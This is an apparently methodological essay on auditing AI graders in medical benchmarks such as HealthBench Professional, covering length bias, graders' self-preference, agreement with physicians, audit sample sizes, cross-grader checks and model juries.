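Length affected the graders' ratings despite explicit instructions to ignore it, so an instruction isn't a reliable safeguard. Length influenced GPT-5 no more than it influenced the clinicians, which is a favourable result for OpenAI. Every other grader was also too lenient about irrelevant content. But GPT-OSS, another OpenAI model, was much more sensitive to length, so GPT-5's result doesn't establish how GPT-5.4 behaves.

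Other studies found that length had little effect. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a verbosity bias below 0.011 across all its graders, though it used a single rubric for pairwise comparison. The study of rare diseases found only weak correlations between length and score, in an analysis its researchers call exploratory. The effect depends on the grader and the format, so evaluators should measure it for the grader they use.

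Length can sway human experts too. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, three physiotherapists compared an AI answer of about 290 words with a human answer of about 55. Their median ratings for the AI and human answers were 5 and 2 for comprehensiveness, and 3 and 2 for clinical accuracy. One pair of answers is not enough to separate the effect of length from that of content. Because the calculation measures bias relative to blinded physicians, if they and the grader both overvalue length, their shared error cancels out of $M$.

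To distinguish deserved credit from bias, the evaluator can group answers by length when counting the failures that the grader marked as passes. If the grader passes a larger share of failures in long answers than in short ones by the same author, length is probably influencing its verdicts.

### The length adjustment in HealthBench Professional

HealthBench Professional reportedly deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. For an answer with score $s$ and a length of $L$ characters above that mark:

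$$s_{\text{adjusted}} = s - 1.47 \times \frac{L - 2000}{500}$$

A 3,000-character answer is 1,000 characters over the 2,000-character threshold, so it loses 2 × 1.47 = 2.94 points. If its score from the grader's verdicts is 50, its adjusted score is 47.06.

A deduction that starts at 2,000 characters doesn't change the scores of shorter answers, so an 800-character answer that scores 40 stays at 40. But if the scoring code applies the same formula to shorter answers, that answer gains about 3.5 points, which is most of GPT-5.4's published 4.4-point lead over physicians. An auditor should therefore check the code, and also whether the physicians' score of 43.7 includes any adjustment.

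The published scores allow a rough estimate of the models' answer lengths. GPT-5.4 lost 3.8 points to the length deduction. At the reported rate, that is about 1,300 characters above the 2,000-character threshold, or an average of about 3,300 characters if most answers exceeded the threshold. Claude Opus 5 lost 13.6 points, which implies an average of about 6,600 characters if Anthropic used the same rate.

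If the physicians' score was not adjusted, GPT-5.4 led by 8.2 points before the deduction, which removed almost half of that lead. The remaining lead is therefore less exposed to length bias than the unadjusted lead.

The deduction is still a crude correction. It lowers the score by the same amount whether the extra text is a necessary warning or padding, and it is the same for every grader, although Williams and colleagues found that graders differ greatly in how they respond to length. If it applies only above the mark, neither a physician's 400-character answer nor a model's 1,900-character answer is penalised, even though the model's is almost five times as long. It also leaves the grader's judgments unchanged, so it can't remove a preference for tidy structure or confident phrasing.

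An evaluator can test for such a preference by calculating $M$ only for pairs of similar length. If the grader still favours the model more than blinded physicians do, and guessing doesn't explain the difference, something other than length is responsible. Rewriting both answers in the same style would then help show whether style is the cause.

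## Check the grader's verdicts against physicians

To measure how a grader treats physicians' answers, an evaluator needs trustworthy verdicts from people. OpenAI released a large set of physicians' verdicts with HealthBench and used them to test GPT-4.1 as a grader. This test of the grader, called a meta-evaluation, is the main evidence that GPT-4.1's verdicts can stand in for physicians'.

### How the HealthBench meta-evaluation works

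Physicians judged model responses one criterion at a time, as the grader does. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, count 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one response paired with one criterion. Most cases (94%) have verdicts from exactly two physicians, and the rest have verdicts from three to five.

The cases use only 34 criteria, which HealthBench shares across many conversations. Most of the benchmark's criteria belong to a single conversation.

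Physicians ruled "met" about 77% of the time. A useless grader that always answered "met" would therefore agree with them on 77% of verdicts. Macro-F1 is a stricter measure because it scores the two kinds of verdict separately and gives them equal weight:

$$F_1^{\text{met}} = \frac{2a}{2a+b+c} \qquad F_1^{\text{not met}} = \frac{2d}{2d+b+c} \qquad \text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{F_1^{\text{met}} + F_1^{\text{not met}}}{2}$$

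$a$ is the number of cases that the grader and physician both marked "met", and $d$ is the number that both marked "not met". $b$ is the number that only the grader marked "met", and $c$ is the number that only the physician did. The useless grader would score 0.87 on "met" and 0 on "not met", for a macro-F1 of 0.44, compared with 1 for a perfect grader.

OpenAI reported a macro-F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on a random 3,000 of the physician-graded examples before using GPT-4.1 to grade Google's AI-written search summaries. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707, which reproduces OpenAI's result. Physicians scored 0.681 against one another, so GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians at least as well as they agree among themselves.

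However, agreement among physicians is not a very high standard. They disagree on 22.5% of cases overall and 25.8% of emergency referral cases, and their macro-F1 with one another ranges from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme. Borgohain and Mariathas argue that GPT-4.1's score of 0.709 reflects this disagreement more than any weakness in the model. That seems right, since no grader can agree with both physicians when they contradict each other.

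### Why physicians' disagreements matter less than a grader's

Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for the source of the disagreement. Differences between physicians in overall leniency accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. Dropping the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

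This means a grader can agree with physicians as often as they agree with one another and still distort a comparison that the physicians would have judged fairly. If 186 physicians shared the grading of a benchmark, most of their individual biases would cancel out over thousands of verdicts. GPT-4.1 gives every verdict, so any bias towards one author stays in the final score.

Some of the disagreement is avoidable. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but on about 13% when it was clear. Real medical uncertainty did not change this rate. Missing information explained only about 3% of the variation, so better-written tasks would leave most of the disagreement.

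Some of the remaining disagreement probably comes from individual physicians being inconsistent. No physician in the HealthBench data graded the same case twice, but Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, asked three physicians to repeat their comparisons of model outputs after two weeks. About 17% of their choices changed. The figure doesn't transfer directly, because they were choosing between outputs rather than judging whether criteria were met, but it suggests that a single physician's verdict is not a very reliable reference.

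### What an agreement figure leaves open

A grader's average error rate doesn't show whether its errors favour the model or the physicians. In an invented example, two graders each mark 1,000 criteria that a model's answers failed and 1,000 that physicians' answers failed. The model and the physicians each deserve half the available points, and all criteria carry equal positive weight.

| Grader | Wrongly credited to the model | Wrongly credited to physicians | Overall error on these criteria | Points added to the model's lead |
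|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 50 (5%) | 50 (5%) | 5% | 0 |
| Biased | 80 (8%) | 20 (2%) | 5% | 3 |

The two graders look identical in a report that gives only the overall rate, but the biased one gives one author a three-point lead over another who is equally good.

Macro-F1 has the same blind spot, and at 0.709 it leaves room for much larger distortions. Suppose physicians rule that each author met 770 criteria out of 1,000. The grader is lenient with the model and strict with the physicians:

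| Author | Unmet criteria wrongly credited | Met criteria wrongly denied | Share graded as met | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 130 of 230 | 49 of 770 | 85% | 0.709 |
| Physicians | 60 of 230 | 180 of 770 | 65% | 0.709 |

By this measure, the grader agrees with physicians equally well on both authors' responses, and the macro-F1 for all 2,000 verdicts is 0.713. Yet the model leads by 20 points when the two should be tied. Nothing suggests that GPT-4.1 is this biased, but a macro-F1 of 0.709 can't rule it out, so it can't show whether a lead over physicians is real.

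The meta-evaluation also covers only part of what the grader does in a comparison with physicians. It checks verdicts on models' responses, and a grader that is accurate on those may still misinterpret a physician's shorthand. The 34 shared criteria may be easier or harder to apply than one written for a single patient's drug interaction. The result is for GPT-4.1, so it is weak evidence about GPT-5.4, the reported grader of HealthBench Professional. An auditor should ask OpenAI for verdict-level results on physicians' answers from the grader that produced the published scores.

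Another study illustrates the risk of testing a grader on some models' reports and then using it to grade other models. In *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), six physicians rated reports on difficult published cases, and the researchers used the ratings to tune the instructions for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B as a grader. The reports came from models by four other developers. GPT-OSS-120B then graded eight models on 190 new cases and ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol first on every part of the task. Sol may well have been the best, but the tuning couldn't have revealed a preference for OpenAI's models because none of them wrote the reports it used.

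### Where graders and clinicians part

Other clinical studies show more clearly what an average can hide. Pakull and colleagues, whose German discharge summaries were also used to test for machine-text preference, had clinicians and graders score other summaries on a five-point scale. Given example judgements, gpt-oss-120b chose a different score from the clinicians on 57.2% of items. The table gives the share of summaries it overrated minus the share it underrated.

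| Criterion | Summaries of clinical reports | Summaries of nursing notes |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensible | +84.8 | +32.0 |
| Accurate | +63.8 | +28.9 |
| Useful | +47.6 | −20.6 |
| Organised | +28.6 | +48.5 |
| Thorough | −37.1 | −69.1 |

The grader was too generous about accuracy and too harsh about thoroughness on both kinds of text, whereas random errors would have put these figures near zero. If physicians write short, correct answers and a model writes full ones with occasional mistakes, the first error helps the model and the second hurts it. The net effect depends on how many criteria of each kind the rubric contains, so an evaluator should check the errors by criterion type as well as by author. The error on "useful" changed direction between the two datasets, so a correction worked out on one kind of text may be wrong for another.

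Pakull and colleagues also had graders look for errors in letters to cancer patients, a task close to checking HealthBench's negative criteria. The most sensitive grader missed 10% of the major and critical errors (interval 5% to 18%) and raised many false alarms. Under one set of instructions, MedGemma 27B found only 13% of the major and critical errors.

One paper concludes that graders diverge from clinicians most where the clinicians are unanimous, which would mean that ambiguity does not explain the disagreement. The evidence for this is mixed. The paper's measure compares the spread of scores, and it penalises any deviation heavily when all the clinicians chose the same score. The graders' average error was slightly smaller on those items.

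#### Close agreement can coexist with favouritism

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) compares model graders with physicians on answers to 3,800 questions from flashcards that German medical students use. Five models answered each question, and ten physicians and nine model graders marked the answers correct or incorrect. Cohen's kappa measures their agreement, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The best grader, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' majority verdict, while physicians averaged 0.709 when each was compared with the other nine.

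Four of the five graders that marked their own answers favoured them, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points relative to graders from other model families. The exception, Qwen3-4B, marked its own answers 4.4 points lower. Gemini 3 Flash, whose verdicts came closest to the physicians', hadn't answered the questions itself, but it still appeared to favour Gemini 2.5 Flash, marking that model's answers as correct more often than unrelated graders did, by at least 4 points.

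Gemini 3 Flash may have graded more accurately than the unrelated graders. Some of them were poor, with kappas as low as 0.327, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the most accurate answers of the five models. Weak graders could have failed to recognise correct answers that Gemini 3 Flash accepted. Comparing each grader's marks for its relatives with the physicians' marks would help distinguish self-preference from more accurate grading, and Philipp and colleagues have the data to do it.

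The graders also rarely expressed uncertainty. Physicians could decline to judge an answer, and the median physician did so for 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash never declined. A preference for familiar text can affect verdicts most when a grader must judge a hard case.

Kocaman and colleagues tested self-preference in a setting closer to a developer's benchmark. They work for John Snow Labs, which makes medical language models, and compared two of its models with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Physicians who didn't know which model had written each output preferred the company's smaller model for factual accuracy in 47% of clinical summaries and GPT-4o in 25%. GPT-4o then ranked the same kinds of output, including its own, without being told which model wrote them.

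GPT-4o's rankings differed significantly from the physicians'. Kocaman and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o recognised its own text and favoured it, but they didn't test that explanation. They also describe its rankings as favourable to their smaller model, which doesn't fit well with strong self-preference. The physicians agreed very poorly with each other on factual accuracy, so differing from them isn't clear evidence of bias. The study gives a good reason to check a grader that marks its own work, but it doesn't measure how much the grader favours itself.

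#### The right verdict for the wrong reason

A grader can reach the same verdict as a clinician for different reasons. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) had three graders judge whether answers to patients' questions left out anything important. In one example, a clinician and a grader both found an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy incomplete. The clinician's reason was that it didn't warn about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the grader's was that it didn't cover when to stop exercising and which conditions make exercise unsafe.

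When both sides called an answer incomplete, their reasons matched fully in 24.6% of cases and partly in 45.2%. These shares are rough, because GPT-5 Mini, one of the three graders, also classified the reasons. The "clinician" verdicts for HealthBench answers came from GPT-4.1, which applied physicians' criteria.

In the study's other dataset, MedExpert, clinicians labeled 540 answers directly. The graders could hardly tell which of these answers were complete. Given a complete answer and an incomplete one, they would have scored the complete one higher between 49% and 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Checklists that a model had written for each question didn't help.

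HealthBench is less exposed to self-preference bias because its criteria list what an answer should contain. An audit should sample heavily from the vague criteria, such as "includes all important safety advice", where the verdict still depends on the grader's judgment.

Larger studies also find gaps between graders and clinicians. Bokov and colleagues cite Shi and colleagues (2026), in which more than 400 physicians rated real cases from several centres and their ratings differed substantially from those of matched AI evaluators. They also cite the study by Williams and colleagues with clinicians in Rwanda, in which even the best of five graders reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of the eleven criteria. Bokov and colleagues conclude that evaluators should validate a grader separately for each criterion. For a comparison with physicians, evaluators should also validate it separately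 for each author.

### Compare the grader's errors by author

The evaluator draws a random sample of tasks that both the model and the physicians answered. A second group of physicians then judges both answers on every criterion, without knowing who wrote them or seeing the grader's verdicts. These physicians should come from outside the group that wrote the baseline answers, and preferably from outside the developer's usual network.

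Two physicians should rule on each criterion independently, with a third deciding when they disagree. Philipp and colleagues used an extra physician in this way and resolved 92% of the answers that had no majority. Because little of the disagreement comes from individual leniency, a third opinion is likely to help more than searching for unusually reliable physicians. Physicians who can't judge a criterion should be able to say so, and the evaluator should report how often this happens for each author.

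The evaluator then counts the criteria the grader wrongly marked as met and those it wrongly marked as unmet. In this invented audit, the physicians judged that each author met 1,200 of 2,400 equally weighted criteria.

| Author | Undeserved credit | Deserved credit withheld | Net effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 100 of 1,200 (8.3%) | 60 of 1,200 (5.0%) | +1.7 points |
| Physicians | 65 of 1,200 (5.4%) | 120 of 1,200 (10.0%) | −2.3 points |

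The grader adds 4 points to the model's lead over physicians, almost as much as GPT-5.4's published lead of 4.4 points. Most of those 4 points come from correct statements by physicians that the grader failed to credit. An audit for undeserved credit alone would have found only about 1.5 of them.

### How many verdicts the audit needs

The rates of undeserved credit in the table, 8.3% and 5.4%, are those that GPT-5 showed on HealthBench for its own answers and for unrelated models'. If the gap between model and physicians were the same size, an audit would need a fairly large sample to detect it. The standard formula for comparing two rates gives the number of unmet criteria per author:

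$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.127}{0.029^2} \approx 1{,}200$$

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 sets the audit's power, its chance of detecting a real difference of this size, at 80%.

The formula assumes independent errors, but a grader that misreads a response may get several of its criteria wrong. Such correlated errors multiply the required number of unmet criteria by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of unmet criteria per response and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors on the same response. With five unmet criteria per response and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.4 and the audit needs about 1,660 unmet criteria per author.

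Physicians have to rule on a criterion before anyone knows whether it is unmet. If half are unmet, physicians have to rule on about 3,300 criteria per author, or roughly 330 HealthBench responses. Two physicians per criterion and two authors bring the total to about 13,300 verdicts before any tie-breaks. That is a lot of work, but it is less than a quarter of the number of verdicts in OpenAI's meta-evaluation, which had 60,896.

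Physicians' mistakes increase the required sample further. Suppose one in ten of the criteria they call unmet is actually met, and the grader correctly credits nine-tenths of those. The audit will count these correct verdicts as errors. The apparent error rates become 16.5% and 13.9%, and the required sample rises from 1,200 to about 3,000 unmet criteria per author, even without clustering. Having a third physician review the disputed criteria can therefore cost less than enlarging the sample.

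HealthBench Professional has only 1,135 criteria, so it can't supply 1,200 unmet ones for each author. With about 600 each, and ignoring clustering, the audit could reliably distinguish a rate of 5.4% only from rates of about 9.7% or higher, so finding no significant difference wouldn't show that the grader is fair.

### Correct the full score

The same sample can correct the benchmark score, a method that statisticians call prediction-powered inference. The evaluator takes the grader's average over all responses and adjusts it by the average difference between physicians and grader on the sample:

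$$\hat{s} = \bar{g}_{\text{all}} + \big(\bar{p}_{\text{sample}} - \bar{g}_{\text{sample}}\big)$$

Here $\bar{g}$ is the average score from the grader's verdicts and $\bar{p}$ is the average from the physicians' verdicts. The evaluator has to calculate the correction separately for each author, because a single correction would move both scores by the same amount and would not remove any bias from the difference between them.

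In an invented example, the grader marks 5,000 responses from each author, and physicians check 300 of each.

| Author | Grader, all responses | Grader, sample | Physicians, sample | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 60.0 | 61.0 | 57.5 | 56.5 |
| Physicians | 45.0 | 44.0 | 45.0 | 46.0 |

The lead falls from 15 points to 10.5. The evaluator could also ignore the grader and compare only the physicians' scores on the sample, which gives a lead of 12.5, but that estimate is less precise. If scores for individual responses have a standard deviation of about 35 points, and the differences between the grader's and physicians' scores have one of about 20, the 95% interval is roughly ±5.6 points without the grader and ±3.5 with it. If the differences vary as much as the scores, using the grader doesn't make the estimate more precise.

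Agnoli and colleagues made a similar correction when they checked whether Google's search summaries matched the pages they cited. They coded 100 statements by hand, and their automatic classifier disagreed with them on 19. In 16 of those, the classifier had wrongly rejected a supported statement. These errors made the raw rate of supported statements too low, so they corrected it to 56.7%. A simple correction from those 100 statements would add 13 percentage points, with a margin of about 8 either way, which is too wide for judging a small lead.

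The correction's accuracy depends on how well the sample represents the benchmark. If the evaluator includes extra emergency cases, each one must count for less in the average. The evaluator also has to repeat the correction for each new version of the model being tested.

For HealthBench Professional, an evaluator could skip the correction by using physicians instead of a model as graders. If two physicians judged both the model's and the physicians' answers on all 1,135 criteria, they would give 4,540 verdicts, about 7% of the number in the HealthBench meta-evaluation.

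## Repeat the grading with models from other developers

Physicians' verdicts are slow and expensive to collect, so a cheaper check is to have models from other developers grade the same answers. If the developer's model has a smaller lead over physicians when a competitor's model does the grading, the original grader may have inflated that lead.

### How to run a cross-grader check

1. Save the model's and the physicians' answers, and don't generate new ones. New answers could be better or worse than the old ones.
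2. Keep the criteria, points, grading instructions and scoring code the same, including any deduction for length.
3. Choose at least two graders from other developers, and test each one against physicians' verdicts before using it.
4. Have every grader mark every answer on every criterion, and drop any criterion that one of them failed to judge.
5. Calculate the model's lead over physicians under each grader.

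Grading one model and the physicians takes 2,270 verdicts from each grader on HealthBench Professional and would take about 97,000 on HealthBench. Outsiders can install the Inspect Evals version of HealthBench instead of rebuilding the benchmark, but they still need the physicians' answers to repeat the grading.

Some competitors' models are good enough to do the grading. Pombal and colleagues tested five large models on HealthBench's physician-graded examples, where GPT-4.1 had scored about 0.71. Qwen 3 235B scored 0.68 and Gemma 3 27B scored 0.61. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick each scored 0.64.

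The result of the check is a difference between two leads:

$$\Delta_K = \big[s_D(\text{model}) - s_D(\text{physicians})\big] - \big[s_K(\text{model}) - s_K(\text{physicians})\big]$$

Here $s_D$ is a score from the developer's own grader and $s_K$ is a score from another developer's grader. A positive $\Delta_K$ means the model leads by more when its own developer's grader does the marking. These numbers are invented:

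| Grader | Model | Physicians | Lead | $\Delta_K$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own | 62 | 45 | 17 | |
| Competitor 1's | 70 | 60 | 10 | 7 |
| Competitor 2's | 55 | 43 | 12 | 5 |

A lead has to be calculated from scores given by the same grader. Competitor 1's lenient grader gives physicians 60 points, while Competitor 2's gives the model 55. Comparing these two scores would make physicians appear to win by 5 points, although they lose under all three graders.

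### Leniency also changes the lead

Equal leniency narrows a lead, because a weak answer has more missing points for a lenient grader to give away. If a grader treats all authors alike, wrongly granting a share $f$ of the points they missed and withholding a share $w$ of the points they earned, then:

$$\text{observed lead} = (1 - f - w) \times \text{true lead}$$

So $\Delta_K$ can be positive only because the competitor's grader is more lenient. To correct for this, the evaluator can have each grader also score answers from a strong model and a weak model, both unrelated to any of the graders. Suppose the developer's grader puts these two models 20 points apart and Competitor 1's grader puts them 14 points apart. Differences from Competitor 1's grader are then 70% as large as those from the developer's grader, so its 10-point lead corresponds to 14.3 points on the developer's scale. This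 reduces $\Delta_K$ from 7 to 2.7. If Competitor 2's grader also puts the two models 20 points apart, its $\Delta_K$ stays at 5.

Real graders differ enough to make this correction necessary. Pombal and colleagues had no physicians' answers, but Meta's Llama 4 Scout can stand in for them here, because it scored 39.2 by the reference vote and none of the graders in this table comes from Meta. The leads are calculated from their published HealthBench scores.

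| Grader | Undeserved credit, unrelated models | GPT-5's lead over Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 35.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.3% | 33.9 |
| Reference vote | | 32.0 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 9.1% | 31.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 8.4% | 27.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34.5% | 20.1 |

Replacing GPT-5 with Gemma as the grader gives a $\Delta_K$ of about 16 points, but much of that could reflect Gemma's leniency rather than bias in GPT-5. Granting everyone 34.5% of their missed points would by itself shrink a 32-point lead to about 21. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stricter grader, $\Delta_K$ is only 2 points. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B gave GPT-5 a smaller lead than Anthropic's and Alibaba's graders did, so a smaller lead under a competitor's grader isn't proof that the original grader favoured GPT-5.

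The lead of 35.9 under GPT-5's grading is still suspicious. A grader that treats all authors alike can shrink a lead but can't widen it, so GPT-5 must have treated the two authors differently unless the vote itself had shrunk the lead. Sonnet also widened the lead, by about half as much.

Repeating the grading of HealthBench Professional with other developers' models could be precise enough to detect a grader effect smaller than the 4.4-point lead that OpenAI reported in April 2026. Because every grader marks the same answers, the evaluator can calculate the difference between graders on each task and then average those differences. Assuming they have a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% interval for the average over 525 tasks would be about ±2.1 points.

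### What juries achieve

An evaluator with several graders can combine their verdicts instead of comparing them one at a time. In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues at the AI company Cohere proposed replacing one large grader with a jury of smaller models from different families. Across six datasets, the jury graded better than a single large model, showed less bias towards its members' own outputs and cost less than a seventh as much.

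An invented example shows how voting dilutes a bias. Five models grade independently, and each wrongly passes 20% of failed criteria, except that one passes 60% of the criteria its own answers fail. A majority vote of the five would wrongly pass 11.9% of that model's failures and 5.8% of other models'. The ratio between the two rates falls only from 3 to about 2, but the boost to the model's score depends on the difference between them, which falls from 40 percentage points to 6.

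Pombal and colleagues tested a jury made up of the largest graders from five developers, including GPT-5. The jury voted on answers to LiveCodeBench, where a program supplies the correct verdicts. The jury's ratio is the rate at which it gives undeserved credit to one author's failures, divided by the same rate for unrelated models' failures.

| Author and juror | Share of tests its code passed | Ratio when it graded alone | Ratio under the jury |
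|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85% | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 83% | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69% | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64% | 1.34 | 0.48 |

The jury removed most of GPT-5's advantage but still passed its faulty code about four times as often as faulty code from unrelated models. One reason is that GPT-5 was one of the five graders. When it passed its own faulty code, only two of the other four had to make the same mistake for the code to get a majority.

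Some of the remaining 4.18 probably also reflects mistakes that are hard to spot. In the table, the jury was most lenient with the best programmer and harshest on the two worst. On IFEval, where the instructions are simpler, the jury's ratio for GPT-5 was 1.10, too close to 1 to count as a preference. In a comparison with physicians, a jury could similarly overlook a subtle fault in a model's polished answer while catching every omission in a physician's short one.

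#### Better graders or more developers

Pombal and colleagues' analysis doesn't support their conclusion that the quality of a jury's members does more to reduce self-preference than the number of model families they come from. They took all 2,497 possible juries of two to six graders and related each jury's features to the average of its members' individual self-preference ratios. This calculation leaves out the self-preference ratio of the jury's combined verdict, so it can't show how much voting helped.

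Juries with more accurate members had higher average ratios on both IFEval and LiveCodeBench, which fits the earlier finding that GPT-5 grades code accurately but with bias. Juries from more families also had slightly higher ratios on IFEval. An evaluator should still want accurate jurors, since poor graders make poor decisions, but accurate jurors can still show self-preference.

#### Mistakes that jurors share

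Voting works best when graders make different mistakes. Pombal and colleagues tested whether they do by selecting the criteria that all twelve models' answers had failed. The correct verdict on each was "not met", so graders that passed the same ones were making the same mistake. Agreement between graders, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.31 on IFEval, from only 60 verdicts, and 0.15 on LiveCodeBench.

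That agreement is modest, but it makes a jury weaker than its size suggests. If the five graders in the invented example all made the same mistakes, they would be no better than one.

Average self-preference on IFEval fell when Pombal and colleagues removed the criteria on which graders often disagreed. For a medical benchmark, sending those criteria to physicians would be safer than deleting them, because they may include the hardest clinical judgements and their removal could change who scores highest.

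#### Medical juries

The medical evidence for juries concerns their agreement with physicians, not self-preference. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) tested a ten-model jury on whether clinical summaries contained particular facts, a task close to checking a rubric. On summaries written with GPT-4o, the jury's kappa with the majority vote of seven physicians was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. The intervals overlap, so the jury may not be better than a single physician, but it met the study's standard for being no worse. A cheaper jury of Claude 3.5, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1 also met that standard.

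A jury with members from several developers can still be strict or lenient as a whole. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 to score ten models' answers on 300 patient records, without identifying which model wrote each answer. The three graders agreed closely, but the jury was consistently stricter than panels of human experts, so the researchers calibrated it on 300 expert scores. An evaluator can't compare a jury's scores for the model directly with a human panel's scores for the physicians, because the difference would partly reflect how strict each set of graders was.

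### Keep the model's relatives off the jury

A jury can also hide self-preference bias if it includes a model from the same developer as the grader. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B was one of the five voters behind the HealthBench reference verdicts. If it and two other voters made the same mistake as GPT-5, the reference verdict was wrong and GPT-5's mistake counted as correct.

They therefore recalculated the ratios without votes from the grader's own family:

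| Grader | Original self-preference ratio | Ratio without its family's vote |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.10 | 1.10 |

GPT-oss-120B appeared neutral when its own vote counted toward deciding which of its answers were correct. Without its vote, it was 26% more likely to pass its own failed answers than those of an unrelated model. The ratio of these two rates changed by at most 0.02 for the ten graders from other developers.

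A jury for OpenAI's comparison with physicians should therefore contain no OpenAI models. Even one OpenAI model among five jurors could favor OpenAI's answers, and no juror has a similar connection to the physicians.

### Graders from different companies can be related

Excluding a developer's own models as graders may not be enough. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies graders related to the model whose outputs helped train the model being graded (the "student"). The grader and the model that generated the training text can be the same model, one can have inherited from the other, or they can belong to the same family. In experiments with several models and benchmarks, graders favoured students trained on the outputs of related models.

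If a competitor trains its model partly on answers from ChatGPT, that model may pick up ChatGPT's patterns, such as the way it words a warning or its standard for a complete answer. An evaluator might then use the competitor's model to check OpenAI's grader, and it could favour OpenAI's answers for the same reasons as OpenAI's own grader. The two graders would produce similar leads, $\Delta_K$ would be close to zero, and the original grader would look fair.

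Li and colleagues found this problem harder to detect than the biases identified in earlier work. A company's name doesn't reveal what its models were trained on, and developers rarely publish enough about their training data for others to find out. An evaluator can reduce the risk by using graders from several developers and looking at each grader's result separately. If three graders give a smaller lead than the developer reported and a fourth matches the developer's result, averaging them would hide the difference. The fourth isn't necessarily the biased one, so physicians should check the criteria on which it differs from the others.

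### Third-party benchmarks

OpenAI cites MedHELM and MedMarks as outside support for its models' ranking, but their value as a cross-grader check depends on which models graded the answers. *MedHELM* (2025) cites the jury paper by Verga and colleagues, but that doesn't establish which models graded a particular result. Questions with a fixed answer leave a grader little room for favouritism, so an auditor should list the grader for all the other tasks in both benchmarks.

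The testing company Artificial Analysis reportedly runs HealthBench Professional independently but keeps the developer's grader, GPT-5.4. Such a rerun can show whether the developer reported its scores honestly and whether a new set of answers scores as well. It can't reveal the grader's bias, because the same bias would affect the rerun.

Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index* provides more independent evidence because it doesn't include HealthBench. It combines six other evaluations, with half the weight on health knowledge and agentic knowledge work, in which a model carries out longer professional tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 currently leads with a score of 58. The index only compares models with one another, so its results can be evidence against a developer's claim to have the best medical model, but not against its claim to beat physicians.

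### Scores from rival developers

Other developers now report higher scores on HealthBench Professional than OpenAI's best result in April, which was 59.0. AnotherWrapper's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a leaderboard of published scores, ranks Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with 69.2. This doesn't necessarily mean that a competitor has beaten OpenAI on its own benchmark, or that the benchmark doesn't favour OpenAI.

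That reading assumes that the same grader produced both scores. Anthropic graded Claude Opus 5 with its own Opus 4.8. If it did the same for Sonnet 5.5, the 69.2 comes from a developer grading its own model, as OpenAI's result does. Anyone citing the 69.2 should confirm the grader in Sonnet 5.5's system card.

Length rules can also differ. The length deduction lowered Opus 5's score by 13.6 points, more than the gap between 69.2 and 59.0. The leaderboard lists Claude Mythos 5 at 66, while Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 lists Mythos 5 at 70.3 before the deduction. A table that combines published scores can therefore mix graders, length rules and test runs.

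Anthropic's results don't show whether Opus 4.8 favors Anthropic's models. On HealthBench, which Opus 4.8 also graded, it scored Opus 5 at 67.1, Mythos 5 at 62.5, Sonnet 5 at 59.2 and itself at 58.8. All four models come from Anthropic, so such a preference could have raised all of their scores without changing their order. Anthropic averaged the scores over five trials, which reduces random variation but leaves any consistent bias in place.

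To measure family preference, both graders have to mark both developers' models. If $a$ and $b$ are models from developers $A$ and $B$, and each developer supplies one grader, the evaluator calculates:

$$F = \big[s_A(a) - s_A(b)\big] - \big[s_B(a) - s_B(b)\big]$$

$F$ is the extra lead that developer A's model gets from developer A's own grader. It combines both graders' biases, so we need a third grader or a sample of physicians' verdicts to tell which grader is responsible.

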